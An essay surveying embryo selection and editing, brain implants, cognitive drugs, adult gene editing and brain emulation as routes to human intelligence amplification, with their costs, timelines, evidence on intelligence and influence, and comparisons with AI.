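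Origin is at an early stage. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), it takes stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and tests which editing tools can correct those mutations. When Tie showed reporters cells that had taken up an editor, she called it "the very first step". One couple who donated three embryos also invested in the company. According to its launch statement, Origin Genomics does only research for now, including on mosaicism, in which an edit reaches some of an embryo's cells but not others.

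The tools are improving. He Jiankui, the scientist imprisoned for creating the first edited babies, born in 2018, used a version of CRISPR that cuts through DNA. Base editing instead changes single letters without cutting both strands. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had used it on early human embryos with high precision, and Tie cites their work as evidence that precise editing is close. One such edit may be enough for a disease caused by a single mutation, but the result is little evidence of how soon anyone could safely make hundreds. In SynBioBeta's article, Anomaly says that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

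Critics doubt that these companies will stop at disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that they are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this, but according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, when an interviewer asked if she would always oppose enhancement, she first answered that the technology wasn't ready. Couples who want to avoid a disease can usually select a healthy embryo instead of editing one. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely says editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people. If he is right, the market for preventing disease through editing is small, which gives investors a reason to hope for a larger one in enhancement.

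The US Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials in which an edited embryo would become a baby. Tie hopes that safety data will persuade Congress to lift the ban, and in an article in *Trends in Genetics* she asks for public funding and new regulatory routes. She has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation might lead to a change. Dozens of other countries also have bans, but a company could look for a country without one. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo, who advises government agencies and companies, fears that this will lead to "genome-editing tourism".

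Embryo selection faces no comparable barrier in the United States, where Nucleus and Herasight already sell predictions of intelligence.

### A budget and a timeline

For parents who already need IVF, embryo selection adds fairly little to the cost. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 to test five embryos for disease risks, and parents could forward the data to Nucleus to predict IQ. MDLinx's *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* reports that another company, Heliospect, charged $50,000 for 100 embryos and claimed a gain of six IQ points. If the claim refers to the best of 100 embryos, it is modest, because by the formula a six-point gain requires a score that explains only 5% of the variance in IQ.

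For everyone else, the main cost is IVF itself. Alexander says a cycle costs $15,000 in the United States and that the price has barely fallen in 25 years, while the cost of sequencing a genome has dropped from about $100 million to about $100. Live Science (2026) reports that a cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars and testing adds thousands more, which most Americans can't afford.

Developing a strong method would cost far more. Benson-Tilsen guesses $200 million to $1 billion and 5 to 10 years, but he has no costed plan and labels his own summary figures "made-up numbers". If the guess is roughly right, a government or a single billionaire could afford it, but the total is about 7 to 33 times the amount Preventive announced.

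| Stage | Cost | Time | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | $15,000 or more per cycle | One to two months | No, but it can buy more cycles |
| Testing and scoring | $3,250 for five embryos, $50,000 for 100 | Short compared with the other stages | Hardly, but it can buy better scores |
| Developing a strong method | $200 million to $1 billion (a guess) | 5 to 10 years (a guess) | Partly |
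| Pregnancy and growing up | The usual cost of raising a child | About 20 years | No |

Money speeds up research most when people can do the tasks in parallel. A rich sponsor could pay a million people to give DNA and take long, reliable intelligence tests, which would improve the genetic scores used to predict intelligence. The sponsor could also fund ten laboratories to try ten ways of growing eggs from stem cells. Animal tests are harder to speed up. A careful laboratory would want to see healthy adult monkeys, and perhaps their offspring, before trying the method on people, and monkeys take several years to mature, compared with about two months for mice. The sponsor might also use money to help change the law or move the research abroad, though neither is certain to work.

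More funding cannot shorten the time children take to grow up. If a fully funded programme began in 2027 and Benson-Tilsen's guess was right, the method would be ready between 2032 and 2037, and the first children would turn 20 between about 2053 and 2058. If the programme tested the first children at age ten before producing many more, the larger group would reach adulthood in the 2060s. Parents who choose an embryo in 2027 would have an adult child by about 2048, probably with a gain of a few points.

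Improvements to the method would be just as slow to take effect. A laboratory that found a better score in 2040 could use it only for children not yet conceived, whereas an AI company can replace its model with a better one within months. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the delay is a problem, but thinks there is probably enough time before advanced AI arrives. The forecasts that AI could automate long research projects by 2028 suggest there is not, although they could be wrong by decades.

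## How fast and how costly is augmenting adult brains?

Augmenting adults would avoid the roughly 20-year wait for a child to grow up, and the augmented person might already run a laboratory or a ministry. Nobody has yet made a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent. Stimulant drugs and electrical stimulation are available now but do little for healthy people. Implants let a few dozen paralysed people operate computers. Adult gene editing and whole brain emulation might do far more, but nobody has tried either on a person for this purpose.

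Tsvi Benson-Tilsen points out that even an adult who became 30 IQ points smarter overnight would have to learn a new field before advancing it, which might take 10 years.

### What implants read and write

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses. An electrode close to a neuron can read these pulses, and it can also write by releasing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Vance's *The Merge* describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. Software learns which pulses go with which intended movements and moves a cursor accordingly. The same signals can control other machines. 钛媒体's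 *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair.

Writing signals into the nervous system is less advanced than reading them. The best-funded example is PRIMA, a chip that Science Corporation places under the retina of people who have lost their central vision. It has 378 light-powered electrodes, while a healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres. The company raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* (Dina, 2026).

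Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. In the usual test, a person selects highlighted squares on a grid, and the rate is

B = log₂(N − 1) · (correct − wrong)/t

where N is the number of squares and t is the time in seconds. On a 30-by-30 grid, a correct selection is worth 9.8 bits, so 60 correct selections in a minute, with no mistakes, give 9.8 bits per second.

In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, which it says is more than most able-bodied people achieve. ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked that comparison. Łysoń's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) gives the previous record as 10.39. *Neuralink* (2026), a compilation of the company's own figures by the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse and reports that some participants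 typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

University groups have published comparable results. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that let one participant type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that an implant at the University of California, Davis, gave a man with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, 99% accurate speech over two years of independent daily use.

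The company Paradromics claims a much higher figure, over 200 bits per second, in *Think Fast*. But its test measured how well software could tell from sheep's brain activity which sounds they were hearing, so it doesn't show that a person could deliberately send 200 bits per second.

### Restoring an ability or exceeding it

For someone who can't move, 10 bits per second is a large improvement, but a person with working hands would have to undergo brain surgery for slightly faster pointing at best. Neuralink's record is therefore evidence that the implant works as a prosthesis, not that it makes its user smarter.

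Musk hopes that faster links between brains and computers will eventually let people merge with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, doubt that the link's bandwidth is the limit. They estimate that people act on only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. If the limit lies in the brain, a faster link won't remove it. A healthy person can also already consult an AI by phone.

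An implant might instead improve thinking itself. Benson-Tilsen suggests using electronics to connect distant parts of a brain. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Artificial links could be faster and take up less space. But current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, he says, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter the brain.

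Going from about 1,000 electrodes to a million takes ten doublings. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, ten doublings would take about 70 years. More money could speed this up, but damage to the brain would grow with the number of threads. With Neuralink's 16 electrodes per thread, a million electrodes would require 62,500 threads. A robot that inserted one thread per second would need more than 17 hours.

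The electrodes also have to keep working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% worked in Arbaugh, whose threads had partly pulled out of the brain, and 39% in the second patient. Neuralink has since changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that connecting a brain to a computer would not obviously make anyone much better at hard problems, because nobody knows how to write a program that does something useful with the brain's signals mid-thought. He is more hopeful about connecting one brain to another, since neurons already adapt to other neurons. Linking two people might need about a hundred times fewer connections, perhaps 10,000, which may soon be feasible. But he isn't sure that two linked people would solve problems much better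 than two people talking.

### Money and trials

Investors are paying for many designs. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion across 31 companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. Precision Neuroscience, which lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface, raised $250 million in September 2026 (Dina, *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*, 2026). Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, started with $252 million. It wants to use ultrasound and molecules that connect with neurons instead of implants in brain tissue, and it is thinking "in decades rather than years" (Observer, *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, 2026).

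China has several programmes. By March 2025, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and its partner NeuCyber had placed Beinao-1, a 128-channel device that lies on the brain's surface, in three patients. The same month, a team in Shanghai implanted flexible electrodes in the brain of a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games using the implant. Later that year, seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030. These devices are also meant to restore lost abilities.

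The slowest part for any company is testing on people. In the United States, a new implant usually goes through a small feasibility study, then a pivotal trial of its safety and effectiveness, and then an application to sell it. Neuralink, founded in 2016, first asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test its implant on people in early 2022. Virgin Radio Dubai, citing Reuters' interviews with employees, reported that the agency refused, partly because of the device's lithium battery. The agency agreed in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the first operation took place eight months later.

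By November 2026 Neuralink had more than 30 participants and permission for its pivotal trial, LINK. The trial will involve people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), researchers will follow participants for 24 months, so someone who receives the implant in 2027 would finish in 2029. Even a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell the device (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

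Neuralink's forecasts have been too optimistic. Musk predicted at least four times from 2019 that human trials were about to begin. At the end of 2025, he promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, so it had added roughly ten by November.

Trials are a fairly small part of the cost. Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, put the median cost of a pivotal drug trial at $19 million. But DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that reaches the market, mostly because so many others fail. Neuralink's $1.24 billion is close to that, and the company doesn't have a product on sale yet.

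Enhancement would come later still. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore implants for healthy volunteers once the technology has proved safe in patients. A regulator can accept some risk of bleeding or infection for a person who can't speak, but that risk is harder to justify for someone who only wants to think faster. However, American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the regulator never assessed, so a healthy customer might not have to wait for a separate approval.

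### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs have already been tested in trials, so anyone who wants to enhance healthy adults could start with them today. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined placebo-controlled trials in people who had slept normally. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a drug against sleepiness, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no detectable overall effect. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about three and two points, but they were measured after single doses and mostly on simple tests of memory and attention.

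The results are worse on harder problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults each of these three drugs and a placebo on different days, without telling them which was which. The participants then solved knapsack problems, choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent more time and tried more combinations, but the sets they chose were worth less. Each move achieved less because their choices became more random. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

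Franke and colleagues (2017) found partly similar results in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, in which 39 chess players played more than 3,000 short games against a computer. Over all games, no drug helped significantly. Players on the drugs thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time. When the researchers left out those games, players scored better on modafinil or methylphenidate than on a placebo. Stimulants might therefore help with hard problems when there is no deadline, although the participants in Bowman's study did worse despite taking longer.

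Electrical stimulation through the scalp has produced even less in healthy young adults. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015), in *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects in healthy populations*, pooled studies of single sessions with a weak direct current and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. Critics objected that the review had excluded many results and combined experiments that were too different. Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults*, found more promising results in a trial of alternating current on 150 people aged 65 to 88. Stimulation for 20 minutes a day over four days improved their recall of word lists for at least a month. Those with the weakest memory gained the most, which looks more like restoring declining memory than raising memory above normal.

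These small effects may have an evolutionary explanation. If a simple chemical change made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already, an argument known as Algernon's law. Some improvements could still be possible, because evolution is slow and a change that was too harmful for our ancestors might be acceptable now. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been a serious disadvantage in a famine but is hardly a problem where food is plentiful. So far, nobody has found a drug that exploits this.

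### Editing the genes of adults

Adult neurons still use many of the genes that affect intelligence, so changing those genes might improve thinking without the wait for a new generation. A treatment would have to carry an editing tool into most of the brain's 86 billion neurons and, as with embryos, make hundreds of changes in each.

Getting gene editors into the brain is the main difficulty. Harmless viruses can carry genes into neurons, but the most commonly used ones are too small for many editing tools, and the immune system learns to attack them, which makes a second dose difficult. Tiny fat particles can carry more and allow repeated doses, but they mostly end up in the liver and don't easily cross from the blood into the brain, so the liver has been the easier target. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor they had designed in about six months for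 his mutation. It had to correct one letter of DNA in some of his liver cells.

Even if edits could be delivered to the brain, an adult would benefit less than an embryo. Suppose a set of edits would add 60 IQ points if made in an embryo. If the treatment reaches 60% of an adult's neurons and 70% of the edits succeed in each, the neurons receive on average 42% of the intended edits, which would add about 25 points if the effect is proportional. If half of the genes' influence comes from brain development in childhood, the gain falls to about 13 points.

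Benson-Tilsen thinks that, optimistically, gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence by at most 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would count as strong amplification, but the estimate assumes the delivery problem is largely solved, and no experiment has shown that such edits raise an adult's intelligence. He also warns that editing tools damage DNA. With billions of edited cells in a brain, even rare damage could cause cancer.

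Price would limit who could use it. Casgevy, the first approved treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States, even though it edits blood stem cells outside the body, where delivery is much easier than in the brain.

Surgeons might also add neurons instead of changing existing ones. Benson-Tilsen describes growing more than 100 million in a laboratory and transplanting them into a brain. A reader who had researched this for several years replied that getting new neurons to connect properly in an adult is very hard, and that wrong connections can do more harm than too few neurons.

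### Whole brain emulation

Emulation differs from the other methods because it would produce software. Researchers would scan a preserved brain, trace its neurons with software, and model how the neurons behave, which the images only partly show. They would then run the model on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. Once one emulation worked, its owner could copy an expert's mind a thousand times without training anyone. If the copies ran at ten times human speed, they would do 10,000 years of one person's work every year.

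Scanning has advanced most, but there is still a very long way to go from flies to people:

| Brain | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it, by 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | All of it, in 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | All of it, in 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, in 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of the cortex, in 2024 |

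The images of the human sample alone took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so images of it would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. At $10 per terabyte, storing them would cost $17 billion.

Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the cost of mapping at about $100 per neuron for a recent project on zebrafish larvae, down from about $16,500 for the roundworm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron. Much of the current cost comes from paying people to correct the tracing software's mistakes, so better AI could reduce it a lot.

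Modelling a brain may be harder than scanning it. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) used the fly map to simulate a whole fly brain with very simple neurons that all had the same basic properties. When the simulated neurons that detect sugar were activated, the model correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts. This is impressive for such a simple model, but the model can't learn. Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists know a fair amount about what happens in a neuron within a second but little about processes that take more than five seconds, which a mind would need to think. A map of a dead brain may not reveal these slower processes.

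A more detailed simulation also needs more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates that running a human brain in real time takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second with simple model neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ with the chemistry as well. The largest supercomputers, which cost several hundred million dollars, reach about 10¹⁸. If simple neurons are enough, one of these supercomputers could run one person at normal speed today. If the electrical details matter, it would take 10,000. Copying a mind would be easy, but running a thousand copies would be affordable only if computing became far cheaper.

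Benson-Tilsen considers brain emulation riskier than the other methods. Partial success might show engineers how to build advanced AI before anyone had a faithful copy of a person. An inaccurate copy might have distorted values, since the deeper brain structures that matter most for values are more varied and so harder to model. One of his readers cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of emulation by 2039, but another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

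### How the methods compare

None of these methods currently combines a large gain with a short wait. The times below are guesses for any method that has not been tried in people. AI that automated research could shorten the laboratory work on all of them, but researchers would still have to wait years to see whether an implant or an edit stayed safe.

| Method | First use in healthy adults | Cost | Plausible gain | Main bottleneck |
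|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Now | Tens of dollars a month | Up to about 3 IQ points' worth on simple tests, for a few hours | More effort doesn't mean better thinking |
| Stimulation through the scalp | Now | Hundreds of dollars for a device | Little or nothing in young adults, some memory in older ones | Weak and inconsistent effects |
| Brain implants | 2030s | Over $1 billion to develop | Slightly faster control of machines, with no known gain in intelligence | Too few connections, and damage to neurons |
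| Adult gene editing | 10 to 20 years | Probably over $1 billion to develop and millions per person | 30 to 45 IQ points at the optimistic ceiling | Getting hundreds of edits into most neurons |
| Whole brain emulation | Decades | $8.6 trillion for one map at present prices | Copies and higher speed, with the original person's ability | Mapping costs and unknown slow processes in neurons |

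## Could augmented people gain outsized influence?

If one of these methods produced a few thousand people far more intelligent than almost anyone alive today, how much power they gained would depend partly on how much intelligence helps people gain influence. Long-running studies suggest that it helps a lot in reaching powerful positions, but most very intelligent people never hold one.

### Intelligence and careers

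The best-known evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971. Its researchers plan to follow more than 5,000 talented people for 50 years, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. They found most of these people by giving young teenagers the SAT, a university entrance test hard enough at that age to distinguish exceptional students from very good ones.

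*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up 1,650 participants about four decades after they had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By then 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms. These rates are far above those of the general population, but they amount to only about 68 professors, 38 executives and 40 lawyers. At least 91% of the participants held none of these positions. A 2015 blog post with the same title, by one of the participants, quotes the group's combined output as 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles, 681 patents and $358 million in grants.

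The project also followed people with much higher scores. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who rises to the top?*, studied 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13, and found many of them in leadership positions in business, medicine, law and science. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 such people with 586 graduate students from leading American science departments. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, so a test taken in childhood identified future high achievers roughly as well as graduate admissions did.

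All these participants came from talent searches, which tend to attract children with ambitious parents and schools. The Swedish army used to test nearly all men at 18, which provides a broader sample. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results of 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them had become chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of the population on cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5%.

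These executives stood out more on what the army called psychological aptitude. Psychologists interviewed each conscript and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company executive scored higher than 92% of the population. In predicting who would become a chief executive, this rating had a weight of 58%, compared with 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height.

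Even the combination of all three traits was far from enough to make someone a large-company executive. More than 60,000 men had a better combination than the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of them worked as managers, more than 100 for every man who ran a large company. The traits explained only about a tenth of large-company executives' extra pay. Some able people may not want the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest workers decide the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty.

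Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) used the same army tests to study Swedish politicians. Politicians scored above the population average, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher than ordinary councillors. Politicians tended to score higher than their brothers, so family background doesn't explain the whole difference.

American estimates suggest a stronger link. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* finds that about half of American leaders attended universities whose average test scores fall in the top 1%, about 50 times the expected share. Among members of the House of Representatives, 20.6% did. But this method counts everyone who attended such a university as scoring in the top 1%, and these universities also provide prestige and connections. The Swedish figures are more reliable because they come from the executives' own test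 results.

### Beyond the normal range

None of these studies included anyone whose intelligence had been raised by technology. Extrapolating the Swedish weights beyond the range of ordinary people gives odd results. Adams and colleagues calculate that one extra centimetre of height helped a man become a chief executive about as much as 0.91 IQ points. Taken literally, a gain of 30 IQ points would help him as much as growing 33 centimetres. That growth would make a man of average height well over two metres tall, and it is hard to believe that company boards would still prefer taller candidates at that height.

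The Swedish test also puts everyone above an IQ of about 126 into a single top category, so it can't show whether someone with an IQ of 160 gets further than someone with 130. The American studies do distinguish between people within the top 1%, and find that more ability still goes with more achievement. They have little data on people beyond the top 1 in 10,000, an IQ of about 156.

The correlation between intelligence and influence may also overstate how much influence enhancement would add. Intelligent people tend to have intelligent parents, who can often also offer money, schooling and contacts, while a genetic or surgical treatment would add only intelligence. Other traits matter too. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) followed 714 students from top American science departments for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields differed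 from the rest in interests, values and personality, and preferred to work longer hours.

However, the correlations might understate the effect in research. There are only so many large companies to run, so a cohort of geniuses could only take those jobs from others, but discoveries have no such limit. Someone who could solve problems that no living person can might gain influence that doesn't show up in any study of ordinary careers, for example by designing a weapon or a much better way to train AI.

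### How augmented people could concentrate power

The most familiar worry is that only the rich would have access to enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's very rough guess is that a strong method would cost $100,000 per genome, which most families couldn't afford. Rich families already have influence that doesn't depend on exceptional intelligence. Adams and colleagues found that heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower on cognitive ability than chief executives of companies without a controlling family. A brilliant heir would be able to expand the company they inherited.

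Readers of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), which proposes human intelligence amplification to philanthropists, raised a related objection. One argued that groups who see others as genetically inferior have nearly always mistreated them, and that if Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would look down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from everyone else. This seems right for gains of a few IQ points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but a group averaging 50 points higher would be easy to notice.

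A state programme could concentrate power more deliberately. A government could pay for the embryos, choose the schools and steer the graduates into ministries and weapons laboratories. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. He points out that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on dangerous AI. Other governments might rush their own AI projects for fear of being overtaken, and could start as soon as they learned of the programme, about 20 years before its first children became adults.

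The government would also have to keep the graduates loyal. Robot soldiers might obey whoever programmed them, but exceptionally intelligent adults could refuse orders, emigrate or try to take power themselves.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that an early cohort could become a power bloc without anyone planning it. If many people received large gains at about the same time, they might form a close community. They would influence one another's opinions, so they could all make the same mistake, and presenting a united view would make them less likely to correct each other's flaws. Because they were so obviously clever, both the public and the group itself might trust their judgment too much. He imagines such a group wrongly persuading society to let it build advanced AI, even without a coup or bad intentions.

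Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a small group of this kind. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that a team of genetically engineered geniuses work out how to build superintelligence safely. They call the fear of a power grab entirely reasonable, but expect the problem to be manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. The first two conditions are hard to meet with embryos, because nobody has seen their character yet and their intelligence is largely fixed before birth. These conditions are better suited to adult enhancement, but no method yet makes adults much smarter.

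### What would limit them

An augmented cohort would have a lot of natural competition unless its members were extraordinarily intelligent. If IQ followed a normal distribution worldwide, the world's 8.2 billion people would include roughly these numbers:

| IQ of at least | If the world average is 100 | If the world average is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 11 million | 1 million |
| 160 | 260,000 | 13,000 |
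| 175 | 2,400 | 60 |

The second column of numbers is probably closer to the truth, because test makers set the average of 100 using people in rich and healthy countries. Real distributions may also depart from the normal curve at the extremes, so the last row is especially uncertain. A thousand augmented people with an IQ of 145 would add at most a tenth of a percent to the number of people already at that level. But a thousand people with an IQ of 175 might outnumber everyone else at theirs. A government or sect that produced them would have a group that nobody else could match by hiring.

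Augmented people would still need boards to appoint them, voters to elect them and soldiers to obey them, because intelligence alone doesn't replace other people's cooperation the way an automated army could. In Sweden, 18,000 managers have better traits than the median large-company executive, which suggests that institutions often pass over able people.

Slow arrival would give these institutions time to respond. The first children with large genetic gains would take about 20 years to grow up and probably another 10 or 20 to reach senior positions. By then others could have copied the method. Benson-Tilsen, in his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, expects adoption to be fairly easy because parents have already had millions of children through IVF. If the method became widely available ten years after the first births, the first children would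 be 30 when the next cohort turned 20. A ten-year lead would help their careers but would hardly be enough to let them take over a country.

Wider access also helps the majority keep a powerful minority in check. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which explains why amplification would help, argues that a technology limited to a few people lets them escape society's rules, while one available to everyone also strengthens those who enforce the rules. This argument works only if amplification is widely available, which he assumes in part 2. He thinks restricting access would be unethical and largely infeasible. The assumption seems weak for a dictatorship, which could ban private clinics and run its own. Public opposition could limit access in democracies too. He roughly estimates that only 30% of people favour using genetic methods to raise intelligence, while 45% favour using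 them to prevent disease.

There are cheaper ways to raise intelligence widely. One reader of *New cause area* claimed that a charity campaigning against lead paint and other sources of lead raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed this but said that humanity especially needs more extremely intelligent people, and that removing lead gives only a one-time gain. For avoiding concentrated power, though, a small gain for a hundred million poor children looks safer than a huge gain for a thousand rich ones.

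### Does intelligence make people strategically competent?

A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that augmented people would be much better at the things that matter most. He noted that millions of people, including mathematicians such as Terence Tao, have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it. He concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter and act on them in time, rises surprisingly little with intelligence. If so, more intelligence might create new problems faster than people learn to handle them.

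Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through. He guessed that he would still conclude that amplification is very valuable, but said the objection makes influencing other traits more valuable, for example through good parenting. In his *FAQ* he adds that if many people had large gains in intelligence, some of them would also happen to be wise and persistent.

The reader's evidence is weaker than it looks, because Tao may have considered the danger and judged it small, or he may prefer mathematics. Neither would show that he is bad at strategy. The evidence does fit the Swedish finding that selection for leadership depends more on character than on cognitive ability. If the objection is right, augmented people are both less useful and less dangerous, because taking over a country also requires strategic competence.

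### Why AI would have the advantage

A company can run as many copies of a capable AI as its chips can support, while a human enhancement programme would need 20 years to raise each brilliant engineer. The AI copies would also all have the same loyalties, unlike a group of enhanced engineers, who would each have their own opinions.

AI could also think faster. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would do almost three years of human thinking in one day. Its design cycle is shorter too. A company that released a new model every six months would produce 40 generations while the first enhanced children grew up.

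In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. It may be possible in principle to build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have built one with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T, even with a head start of 2 to 20 years. They don't think brain–computer interfaces would solve the problem, because a screen already sends text into the brain quickly, and to do better an interface would have to connect new information to a person's existing beliefs and skills, which the brain stores in a format that nobody knows how to read. They also argue that even someone who could control ten computers by thought would lose to an AI that controlled a million.

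Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees the same advantages as a reason for people to merge with machines. He thinks somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to watch every small group with a few graphics chips. People using tools with their hands couldn't compete with such an AI. He would therefore start with a brain–computer interface that cuts the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers.

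The first step would leave most of the speed gap between people and AI. An interface could remove the delay in typing a thought, but a person who needs a second to form the thought would still need that second. An AI a thousand times faster could use it to do what would take the person about 17 minutes. An uploaded mind could run faster and copy itself, so it might be able to compete. But its owner could then run a million copies of one loyal person, which brings back the danger that AI workforces pose. Buterin makes a stronger case that a ban on advanced AI would be hard to enforce forever than that people could merge with machines in time.

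### Is enhancement still worth hastening?

Yudkowsky and Soares want human enhancement anyway, but only after governments have shut down the companies that build frontier AI. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves, and so might work out how to make superintelligence safe if they had years or decades. They also trust such people more than AI, because enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. One reader of *New cause area* was less reassured, because ordinary human emotions include tribalism. The reader proposed subsidising cognitive enhancement only for people who also accepted moral enhancement.

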